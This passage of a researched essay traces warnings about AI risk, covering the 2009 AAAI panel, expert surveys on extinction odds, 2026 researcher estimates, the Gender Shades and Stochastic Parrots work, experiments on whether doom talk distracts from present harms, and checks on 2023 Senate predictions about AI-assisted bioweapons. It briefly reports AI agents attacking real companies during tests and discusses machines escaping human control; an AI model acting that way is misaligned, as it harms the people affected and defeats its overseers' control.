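Michie did go on to warn, in the *Nature* article, that city dwellers might come to depend on automated systems that nobody could fully understand or control, and he proposed auditing the programs. He then tried to hold a second conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not raise the money or find enough participants. His warning was early, and the people who showed little interest were mostly other experts.

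### The panel that wanted to reassure people

The next collective statement came from the AAAI panel of 2008–09, which Russell and his co-authors quoted in 2015. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, later one of the world's best-known AI teachers, and Thomas Dietterich, later president of the association. The panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, and the interim report by its two chairs, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), recorded similar doubts about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems".

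The group that had studied these fears proposed telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. This was close to the opposite of a warning, and it came from a panel of leading AI researchers fourteen years before Russell told senators that humanity had ignored Turing. The panel did urge early work on the possibility that criminals or hostile governments would use AI to study people and attack them in secret.

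The chairs' interim report summarised a discussion among people whom the AAAI had chosen, so it was not a vote of the profession. But Selman confirmed the general mood in *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a talk given about five years later. He recalled that warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them "too alarmist". By the time of the talk, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. He attributed it mainly to machines having at last begun to see and hear, thanks to neural networks that many researchers had given up on. The researchers had reached no consensus about what to do, he said.

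Ng was among those who had not changed their minds. In March 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, he said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Russell later answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. They disagreed about how long preparation takes. Ng was right to wait if researchers can solve the control problem once they have something to control, but if the work will take decades, they need to start well before the machines arrive.

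### What the surveys found

After 2010 several groups began asking researchers directly about the risk. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence being developed around 2040–2050. On average, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result for humanity at about one in three. Many of them had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, so they were more interested in the subject than most AI researchers.

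Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed a much broader group, people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Asked in | Invited | Answered | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence by | Median chance of extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | Not asked in this form |
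| 2022 | 4,271 | 738 (17%) | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 (about one in seven) | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (10%), of whom 1,580 counted | 2042 | 10% |

AI Impacts published the results of the last round only in September 2026. The final column shows answers to the question of how likely AI is to one day wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, so a respondent who expects people to survive under machine rule could still give a high number. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version in 2023, and their mean was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, because a minority of very worried people pulled the average up.

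Since 2016, AI Impacts has also asked respondents to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. The median for "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was already 5 per cent in 2016 and was still 5 per cent in 2023, when the median for "extremely good" was 10 per cent, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. That year, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

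The answers depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment resulting from "human inability to control" advanced AI. Their median was 10 per cent, twice the median for the version that asked about AI advances of any kind. These medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI might cause such a result. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Forecast dates vary even more with wording. In the latest round, the even-odds date for automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines that can do every task.

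Dietterich was one of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its 2023 survey. He declined after reading the questions because many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", as he told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others did the same, the sample lost sceptics. But the surveys may also miss alarmed researchers. AI Impacts thinks its latest sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on, and some of the most alarmed researchers work at those companies.

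Grace, who has led all four rounds, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings. The questions have hardly changed since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which counts in the method's favour. Slanted wording might raise every answer, but it cannot explain why the even-odds date moved twelve years earlier between 2022 and 2023. A change in the sample might explain some of the shift, since AI Impacts went from two conferences to six publication venues that year, but ChatGPT is a likelier cause.

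About nine in ten of those invited did not answer, so the latest figures are a poor measure of exactly how worried the profession is, but they are reasonable evidence that the worry is not confined to a fringe. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that when AI Impacts pooled three versions of the extinction question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

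The same people were more worried about other risks than about extinction. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. These results are compatible, because someone can think a disaster has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something else.

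When concern became common depends on what counts as concern. By 2016, and perhaps earlier, it was common for published AI researchers to see a small but real chance of catastrophe. The surveys can't show whether this was true before then, so they document about one decade of concern rather than several. The field's most famous figures began raising the alarm publicly in 2023. At the end of 2024, only a minority supported slowing down, with 34 per cent of respondents saying a slower pace would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent a faster pace and 29 per cent the current pace.

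It may since have become the majority position. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so the gap between 34 per cent and more than half may overstate the change. But much happened between them, including attacks by AI agents on real companies during tests.

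### The disagreement in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Several researchers then gave their own estimates of the risk, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of them. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50 per cent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

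These people know the newest systems well, but they chose to speak after a colleague's dramatic resignation, and researchers who thought the risk was tiny had less reason to say so that week. Their risk estimates also aren't directly comparable, because Hubinger's covers a fixed period, Irving's has no time limit, and Williams's applies only if governments and companies do nothing.

Published lists of such estimates make the problem worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a range from less than 0.01 per cent, for LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the Louisville computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and lists Christiano at 46 per cent. In 2023 Christiano gave that figure as the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in the same period at 20 per cent. Forecasters in a long tournament run by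 the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3 per cent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

LeCun has not softened his view. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S.", arguing that language models lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and a grasp of the physical world. Earlier that year he had written that before worrying about controlling machines much cleverer than us, we needed at least "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". That remark is harder to defend now that OpenAI is publishing collections of mathematical results from its models. LeCun could fairly reply that a cat can cross a room without mathematics, and that language models still don't understand the room as a cat does, but a machine could do a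 great deal of harm with code and mathematics alone.

Ng told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source systems. That motive might explain some of what company leaders say, but it doesn't explain the warnings from Bengio, who was a university professor, or Hinton, who had resigned from Google.

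In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk, whether high or low, are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have neither a record of similar events to count nor a tested theory to calculate from. Hinton partly agrees, but he treats the uncertainty as a reason for caution. In September 2026 he told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", though he called a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

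## Did AI ethics researchers warn first?

AI ethics researchers warned early about biased face-analysis software, language models that repeat prejudice, and people mistaking fluent text for thought. They were largely right about all three. Very few of them warned that machines might take control, and many regard that fear as a fantasy. When people on both sides say "we warned first", they are mostly talking about different harms. Much of their quarrel since 2023 has been over which harms are serious.

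### How they put the claim

The pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others, in a footnote. They replied on 31 March 2023 through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real media, and said "Stochastic Parrots" had already proposed them. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. The letter, they wrote, addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce.

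Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell said in 2023 that their 2021 paper had already proposed the watermarking that the pause letter recommended. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" did raise watermarking before the letter, as a question in a passage about speech recognition, but it cited three earlier works on the subject. Their complaint that the letter addressed none of the present harms goes too far, because watermarks are a response to synthetic media, the second harm on their list.

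The most popular version of the claim is Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), a reprint of an article in the American edition. It profiles Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Safiya Noble, Rumman Chowdhury and Seeta Peña Gangadharan, who study how automated systems treat people with little power. "This is a movement that's been more than a decade in the making," Gebru told the magazine. Noble's suspicions went back to 2009, when she watched Google scan library books and guessed that the company wanted them to train its software. No one can verify when she formed that suspicion, and Google said only that its models train on data from the open web. Her 2018 book *Algorithms of Oppression*, which grew out of a search for "Black girls" that returned pages of racist pornography, is firmer evidence.

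The magazine quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, then asked how that risk would have changed "if we'd listened to Gebru". The question is odd because Gebru had not warned of extinction, but it has a reasonable answer, which depends on what she and her co-authors asked for in 2021.

In her memoir *Unmasking AI* (2023), Buolamwini objected that prioritizing hypothetical extinction draws money and legislators' attention away from people whom AI systems already harm. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna went further in *The AI Con* (2025), arguing that people who promise an AI utopia and people who warn of AI doom share the mistaken belief that enormously powerful machines are on the way. Someone who takes extinction seriously could accept much of Buolamwini's argument, which is about priorities, but Bender and Hanna's depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

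### "Gender Shades"

As a student, Buolamwini found that face-detection software often missed her dark-skinned face, so she tested her projects on her fair-skinned roommate. Some years later, another program did not detect her face until she put on a white Halloween mask. She and Gebru then set out to measure the problem.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial products that guess whether a face is male or female. Existing collections of test photographs were unsuitable for comparing groups because about 80 per cent of the people in one and 86 per cent in another had lighter skin. They therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries chosen because their parliaments had many women and their populations lay near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist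 made the final judgement of each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the upper three types as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

| Share of faces given the wrong gender | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
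| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The bottom row shows why the companies could have missed this. A product that is right about 94 per cent of the time sounds ready to sell, but darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the sample, accounted for between 61 and 72 per cent of the errors. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the pictures were consistent and the population mixed. The pattern was the same, and every mistake Microsoft's product made there was on a darker-skinned woman. The researchers were careful about the cause, noting that darker skin might go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data.

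"Gender Shades" (2018) warned that police could wrongly accuse someone of a crime after an "erroneous but confident misidentification" from security video. This later happened in Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on a false facial recognition match in 2020. In 2023 they held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours on another false match.

Buolamwini and Gebru's experiment is less direct evidence for that warning than people often assume, because guessing a stranger's gender is a different task from matching a face to a name. They wrote that others would have to check whether the gaps appeared elsewhere. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology did so in 2019 and found that many face-matching programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, though results varied widely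 between programs.

Buolamwini and Gebru were not the first to find a gap either. They cited a 2012 study by Brendan Klare and colleagues, which found that face recognition of the kind American police use was less accurate for women, Black people and those aged 18 to 30. Buolamwini and Gebru added an analysis of skin type and gender in combination, and they named the companies. Naming them seems to have prompted improvements. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji retested the products in 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 2 per cent at Microsoft, 4 per cent at Face++ and 17 per cent at IBM.

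### What "Stochastic Parrots" argued

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked how big a language model should be and gave several reasons to think developers were making them too big. They did no experiments of their own. According to UW News, Bender described the paper as the first exhaustive review of research on the risks of rapidly growing language technology.

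Bender and colleagues began with the environment, citing an estimate that researchers had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide by using an automated search to design and train one model, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. Google engineers later wrote that the true figure was about 88 times smaller, because the search had used small trial models and efficient hardware. Google had an interest in saying so, but it had also run the original search. In the same passage, Bender and colleagues made a less famous point, that the cost of running a model for its users might in the long run greatly exceed the cost of training it. That is very plausible now that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

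Bender and colleagues also argued that even a huge sample of the internet doesn't represent humanity, because some people write far more of it than others. OpenAI had collected the data for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67 per cent of American users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Filtering can skew the data further. Google built one large dataset by throwing out every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, which also removed discussion by gay and transgender people who use some of those words about themselves. Bender and colleagues proposed that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document.

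"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) urged developers to document their training data, but when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose how it had built the training set. This is a good example of an expert warning that the people responsible read and declined to follow. However, Bender and colleagues were wrong to doubt that even large corporations could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changing social attitudes. Leading companies now release new models several times a year, though they don't train each one from scratch, and chatbots can search the web.

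Their best-known argument is that a language model has no access to meaning, because it learns to predict text, which is only the form of language without the meanings that people attach to it. They reasoned that its output is therefore not grounded in "any model of the world" or of the reader's mind. They called such a model a stochastic parrot, "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". As evidence, they cited studies in which models' apparent ability disappeared when researchers removed accidental clues from tests of language understanding.

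Bender had made the argument more vividly the year before, in a paper with the computational linguist Alexander Koller. They imagined an octopus that taps the undersea cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate one of them. When a bear attacks the other, she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, but the octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears and sticks are. Bender and Koller printed GPT-2's replies to a similar plea for help, which were useless, though today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears.

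These systems have learned from pictures, human ratings and automatic tests as well as text, so they are no longer the kind of model that Bender and her co-authors defined. But even if a system were trained only on text, it wouldn't follow that it had no model of the world. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the activity inside the model, and when they altered that activity, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered position. Othello is far simpler than the real world, but one counterexample is enough to show that the inference fails.

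In a footnote to the 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues offered a different defence. They suggested judging whether a system has communicative intent by asking whether it, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it says. By that test, no improvement in ability could make a language model a speaker. This is a respectable view of what speaking involves, but it doesn't address what a machine can do, so it can't support a forecast that "powerful digital minds" will remain imaginary. The reply to the pause letter relied on such a forecast when it listed "human-competitive intelligence" among the things people had only imagined.

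The rest of the paper is about what happens when people mistake machine-generated text for a person's words. Bender and colleagues expected models to repeat and amplify the prejudices in their data. They warned that services could use models to write students' term papers, that extremists could use them to fill message boards with fake supporters, and that users could extract private details from a model's training data. They also cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". By 2023 many students were handing in machine-written essays. Fake extremists are harder to count, so it is unclear how accurate that warning was.

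The paper also suggests a simpler explanation than Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of alien drives for how chatbots drive users to delusion. This explanation requires only that people readily see a mind behind fluent words.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" ends by asking researchers to weigh the risks before building larger models, and calls work on "synthetic human behavior" a "bright line in ethical AI development". Timnit Gebru and her co-authors presented the paper in March 2021, twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies that followed its advice would have built smaller models more slowly, which is roughly what the pause letter asked for two years later. Gebru and her co-authors did not warn of extinction, but they recommended restraint in building large language models before the people who warned of it did.

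### Gebru leaves Google

Google and Gebru disagree about whether it fired her. She had led its ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, and MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that the company forced her out on 2 December 2020 after a long dispute over the release of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. By her account, the paper had passed the usual internal approval before managers told her to remove all Google employees' names from it. She replied that she would remove hers if the company told her who had criticised the paper and made its reviews more open, and that otherwise she would consider resigning. She also wrote to a group of women colleagues, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices", and learned the next day that her job was over.

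Google maintained that she had resigned. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, said the paper "surveyed valid concerns" but "ignored too much relevant research", including work on making models more efficient. The later correction to the 284-tonne figure suggests that he had a point about the energy section, but that hardly explains why Google didn't ask for another paragraph. By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against the dismissal. Dean apologised in 2021 for how the company had handled her exit. According to the Daily Dot, Google also fired Mitchell that year. The published paper credits her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether".

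Google's attempt to keep its name off the paper also brought it a large audience, whereas Turing's talk went almost unread for decades. Bender told Tech Brew (2021) that the paper had attracted attention because of the connection to Gebru's firing, and that readers were left wondering why anyone would lose a job over it. The industry went on building bigger models despite the paper's warning.

### "Existentially serious"

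Many AI ethics researchers were angry when Hinton left Google in 2023 and newspapers treated him as the man who had warned about AI. Fortune (2023) reported that Mitchell was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's removal.

On CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* on 2 May 2023, Tapper asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he wished he had done more to stand behind whistleblowers such as Timnit Gebru. According to a transcription in the forum post *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, Hinton replied that their concerns were "rather different" from his, that it is easier to speak up after leaving a company, and that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

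Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who now runs the Signal Foundation, told Fast Company that it was "disappointing to see this autumn-years redemption tour" from someone who hadn't shown up when Gebru and Mitchell took real risks much earlier in their careers. In a passage of the interview that Hasnain, a reader, reposted in *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called it "stunning" that anyone could talk this way about harms that already fall hardest on Black people, women and disabled people. Rolling Stone's writer made the same objection, writing that worsening racism and sexism "is an existential concern".

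Hinton and his critics used "existential" in different senses. Hinton meant a threat to the existence of humanity, which makes his comparison correct almost by definition, however likely or unlikely the threat is. His critics meant a threat to the lives and livelihoods of particular people, and that danger was real for Porcha Woodruff. It would have been better to ask Hinton how likely he thought a takeover was, since a small chance of an enormous loss has to be weighed against smaller losses that are certain. He later told Rolling Stone that he stood by his comparison, but that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently".

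But Hinton had not really answered Tapper's question. Having different concerns from Gebru's would explain why he never worked with her, but not why he said nothing when she lost her job. He told Rolling Stone that he had never dealt with her at Google and that colleagues he trusted disagreed about what had happened. That is a fair reason for keeping quiet about a personnel dispute, but a weaker one for keeping quiet about the paper, which he could have read.

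The Daily Dot quoted a complaint that Hinton was raising "the very same" concerns that had cost Gebru her job. This was partly true. Hinton had told the New York Times that he feared machines taking over, and also an internet so full of false text and pictures that people could no longer tell what was real. Bender and Gebru had already written at length about synthetic text.

Chowdhury, who once led an ethics team at Twitter, said that people like Hinton who fear AI doom tend to be wealthy, white and male, so they seldom suffer from structural inequality and don't see it as the main problem. She may be right about why they were slow to notice bias, but her explanation isn't evidence about whether a machine could escape control.

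### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes the editorial and disputes it. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had made a point similar to the editorial's in 2016, also in *Nature*. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, which came out before ChatGPT, thought stories about superintelligence might distract from more pressing problems.

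The best test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), a set of three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, run by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

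If reading about doom distracts people from present harms, those who have just read about it should rate present harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the difference between the two groups' ratings.

| Experiment | Participants | Rating of present harms | Change after doom headlines | Clear after correcting for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2024 | 3,000 (US) | Capability, 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
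| 2, May 2024 | 3,000 (US and UK) | Impact, 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| 2, May 2024 | As above | Likelihood, 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| 3, June 2024 | 4,800 (US) | Capability, 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| 3, June 2024 | As above | Impact, 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
| 3, June 2024 | As above | Likelihood, 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

Only one row fits the distraction theory. In the second experiment, people who had read about doom thought present harms were somewhat more likely, but would matter less if they happened. That drop in importance did not appear in the third, larger experiment, whose results are consistent with a fall of perhaps 0.2 points but hardly with one of 0.4. The doom headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but every group still thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

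This is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people care less about bias. It is much weaker evidence against critics' usual charge, which concerns ministers, editors and research funders. Their time and money are limited, so attention to one subject may leave less for another. Participants in an online survey have no such limit and can rate both dangers as serious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction, setting the Zurich result beside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI overlook documented harms. It concludes that the effect on funding and regulation remains an open question.

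Hoes put her result more cautiously than her title does, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, was less cautious, declaring that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It also complained that Hoes had described fear of extinction as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the study. The phrase suggests that she did not want to help people who warn of extinction, though her findings supported their case.

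Nobody seems to have measured whether warnings about extinction distract institutions from AI's present harms, and the obvious examples are mixed. Only one of Schumer's nine Senate forums was about doomsday scenarios. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, a year after the extinction statement, and most of its rules concern present uses such as hiring and policing. But the British government focused its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park on the most advanced models and gave present harms less priority. *Rolling Stone* cited a report in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's law in the same period that Altman signed the statement on extinction. This is probably the most worrying form of distraction, and it depends more on what companies do in private than on what the public reads.

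Concerns about AI's present harms and about existential risk can support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argued that the social and political damage AI does today can make other threats to humanity worse, even without superintelligence. If that is right, some of the rules Gebru wants would also reduce the risk Hinton fears.

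### First at what?

Joseph Weizenbaum worried about people's trust in chatbots before most of today's AI ethics researchers were born. In the mid-1960s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Users confided in it, which startled him. His secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. Some psychiatrists thought such programs might one day treat patients.

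In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should not do some things, such as judging people or caring for them, even if someone can make them do it. Bender and colleagues cited the book when they discussed people's readiness to find meaning in machine text. But their objection that models don't understand becomes harder to defend with every improvement in the models, whereas Weizenbaum would have objected even to a machine judge that understood the law perfectly well.

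Weizenbaum also wrote a chapter about programs that people go on obeying after they have grown too large for anyone to understand. That puts him close to Wiener and Michie, and makes him a forerunner of the risk advocates too. He expected speech-recognition machines to be so expensive that only governments and perhaps a few huge companies could afford them, and he feared they would use them to listen to telephone calls. The fear was reasonable, but he was wrong about the price, since speech recognition now comes free with phones. McCarthy attacked the book almost at once in a review called "An Unreasonable Book", much as Samuel, another leading expert, had quickly rejected Wiener's warning in print.

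Discrimination by computer also has an older history. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that St George's Hospital Medical School in London had been discriminating through a program that sorted applicants. The programmer had designed it to copy the choices of the school's human selectors, and it marked down women and people with non-European names. Bender and colleagues described the same mechanism in 2021. Rolling Stone's history mentions neither Weizenbaum nor St George's.

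| Harm | An early warning | Later work that made it widely known |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take control | Butler, 1872, in a novel; Turing, 1951 | Bostrom, 2014 |
| Automation destroys jobs | Wiener, around 1950 | Many |
| A machine pursues a badly chosen goal | Wiener, 1960 | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 |
| People trust a program that only seems to understand | Weizenbaum, 1976 | Bender and colleagues, 2021 |
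| Software copies past discrimination | Commission for Racial Equality, 1988 | Noble, 2018 |
| Face analysis fails women and Black people | Klare and colleagues, 2012 | Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018 |
| Large language models spread bias and synthetic text | Several groups, 2019–2020 | Bender and colleagues, 2021 |
| Fear of superintelligence distracts from present harms | Crawford and Calo, 2016 | *Nature*'s editors, 2023 |

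AI ethics researchers do best in the rows where somebody could measure the harm soon after describing it. Buolamwini and Gebru could test a product and soon embarrass its maker, who could then fix it. Someone who warns that a machine may one day take control has nothing comparable to test, so the worse record on that side partly reflects the subject. For the same reason, a good record on face recognition is no guide to who is right about superintelligence, about which Gebru and Bender have made confident predictions of their own.

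## How have the predictions made in the 2023 hearings fared?

The fear that machines will take control can't be tested the way Buolamwini and Gebru tested face-analysis software. But on 25 July 2023 Amodei, Bengio and Russell also made more specific predictions to senators, some with dates that have now passed.

| Who | Claim | Falls due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | In two to three years AI may supply every missing step in a biological attack | July 2025 to July 2026 | Not shown; a large laboratory trial found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models |
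| Amodei | Developers will at least once judge a system safe after testing and be wrong | No date | Borne out in spirit, though the harm came during a test |
| All three | AI disinformation threatens the 2024 election | November 2024 | Fakes appeared; little sign that they mattered much |
| Bengio | Human-level AI within "a few years or decades" | 2043, in his written version | Open |
| Hassabis, quoted by Russell | The chatbots of 2023 will look trivial in "maybe a couple of years" | About July 2025 | Largely right |
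| Russell | More data and computing power are unlikely by themselves to lead to AGI | No date | Not refuted, and hard to test |
| Russell | Language models can't do multi-digit addition correctly | Described 2023 | Too strong then, out of date now |

### Biological attacks

Amodei made the most precise forecast of the afternoon. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that people can't get from Google or textbooks, and that the AI tools of 2023 could fill in some of it, though unreliably. He added that a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems of two or three years later suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in the rest, "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks".

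*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) is more careful than his spoken version, which left out the condition "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". Blumenthal had read the written statements, but he also left out the condition and presented the risk as something to expect. In his opening remarks he said that some witnesses had put the timeline "at 2 years before we see" the most severe biological dangers. At the end of the hearing Amodei named the years himself, saying he would "target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

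His extrapolation started from what goes into an AI system. He estimated a system's power by multiplying the number of chips that train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training algorithms. The number of chips was growing two to five times a year, speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year:

growth per year ≈ (2 to 5) × (1.4 to 2) × 2 ≈ 6 to 20

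Over three years, that comes to a factor of between 180 and 8,000. The forecast also requires that the more powerful systems can supply the missing pieces, and that a malicious person with little training can use them.

The evidence for the first step is fairly good. In April 2025 TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, while virologists working within their own specialities averaged 22.1 per cent. By the following spring the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices who took the test with a model's help scored 28 per cent, which was better than the experts but about half what the models scored alone.

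The most serious test of the second step so far was a laboratory study. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

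Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it. The people with AI got further through the steps and were faster at growing cells, but the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced.

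The trial also shows that informed people can misjudge this question badly. Before the results came in, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent.

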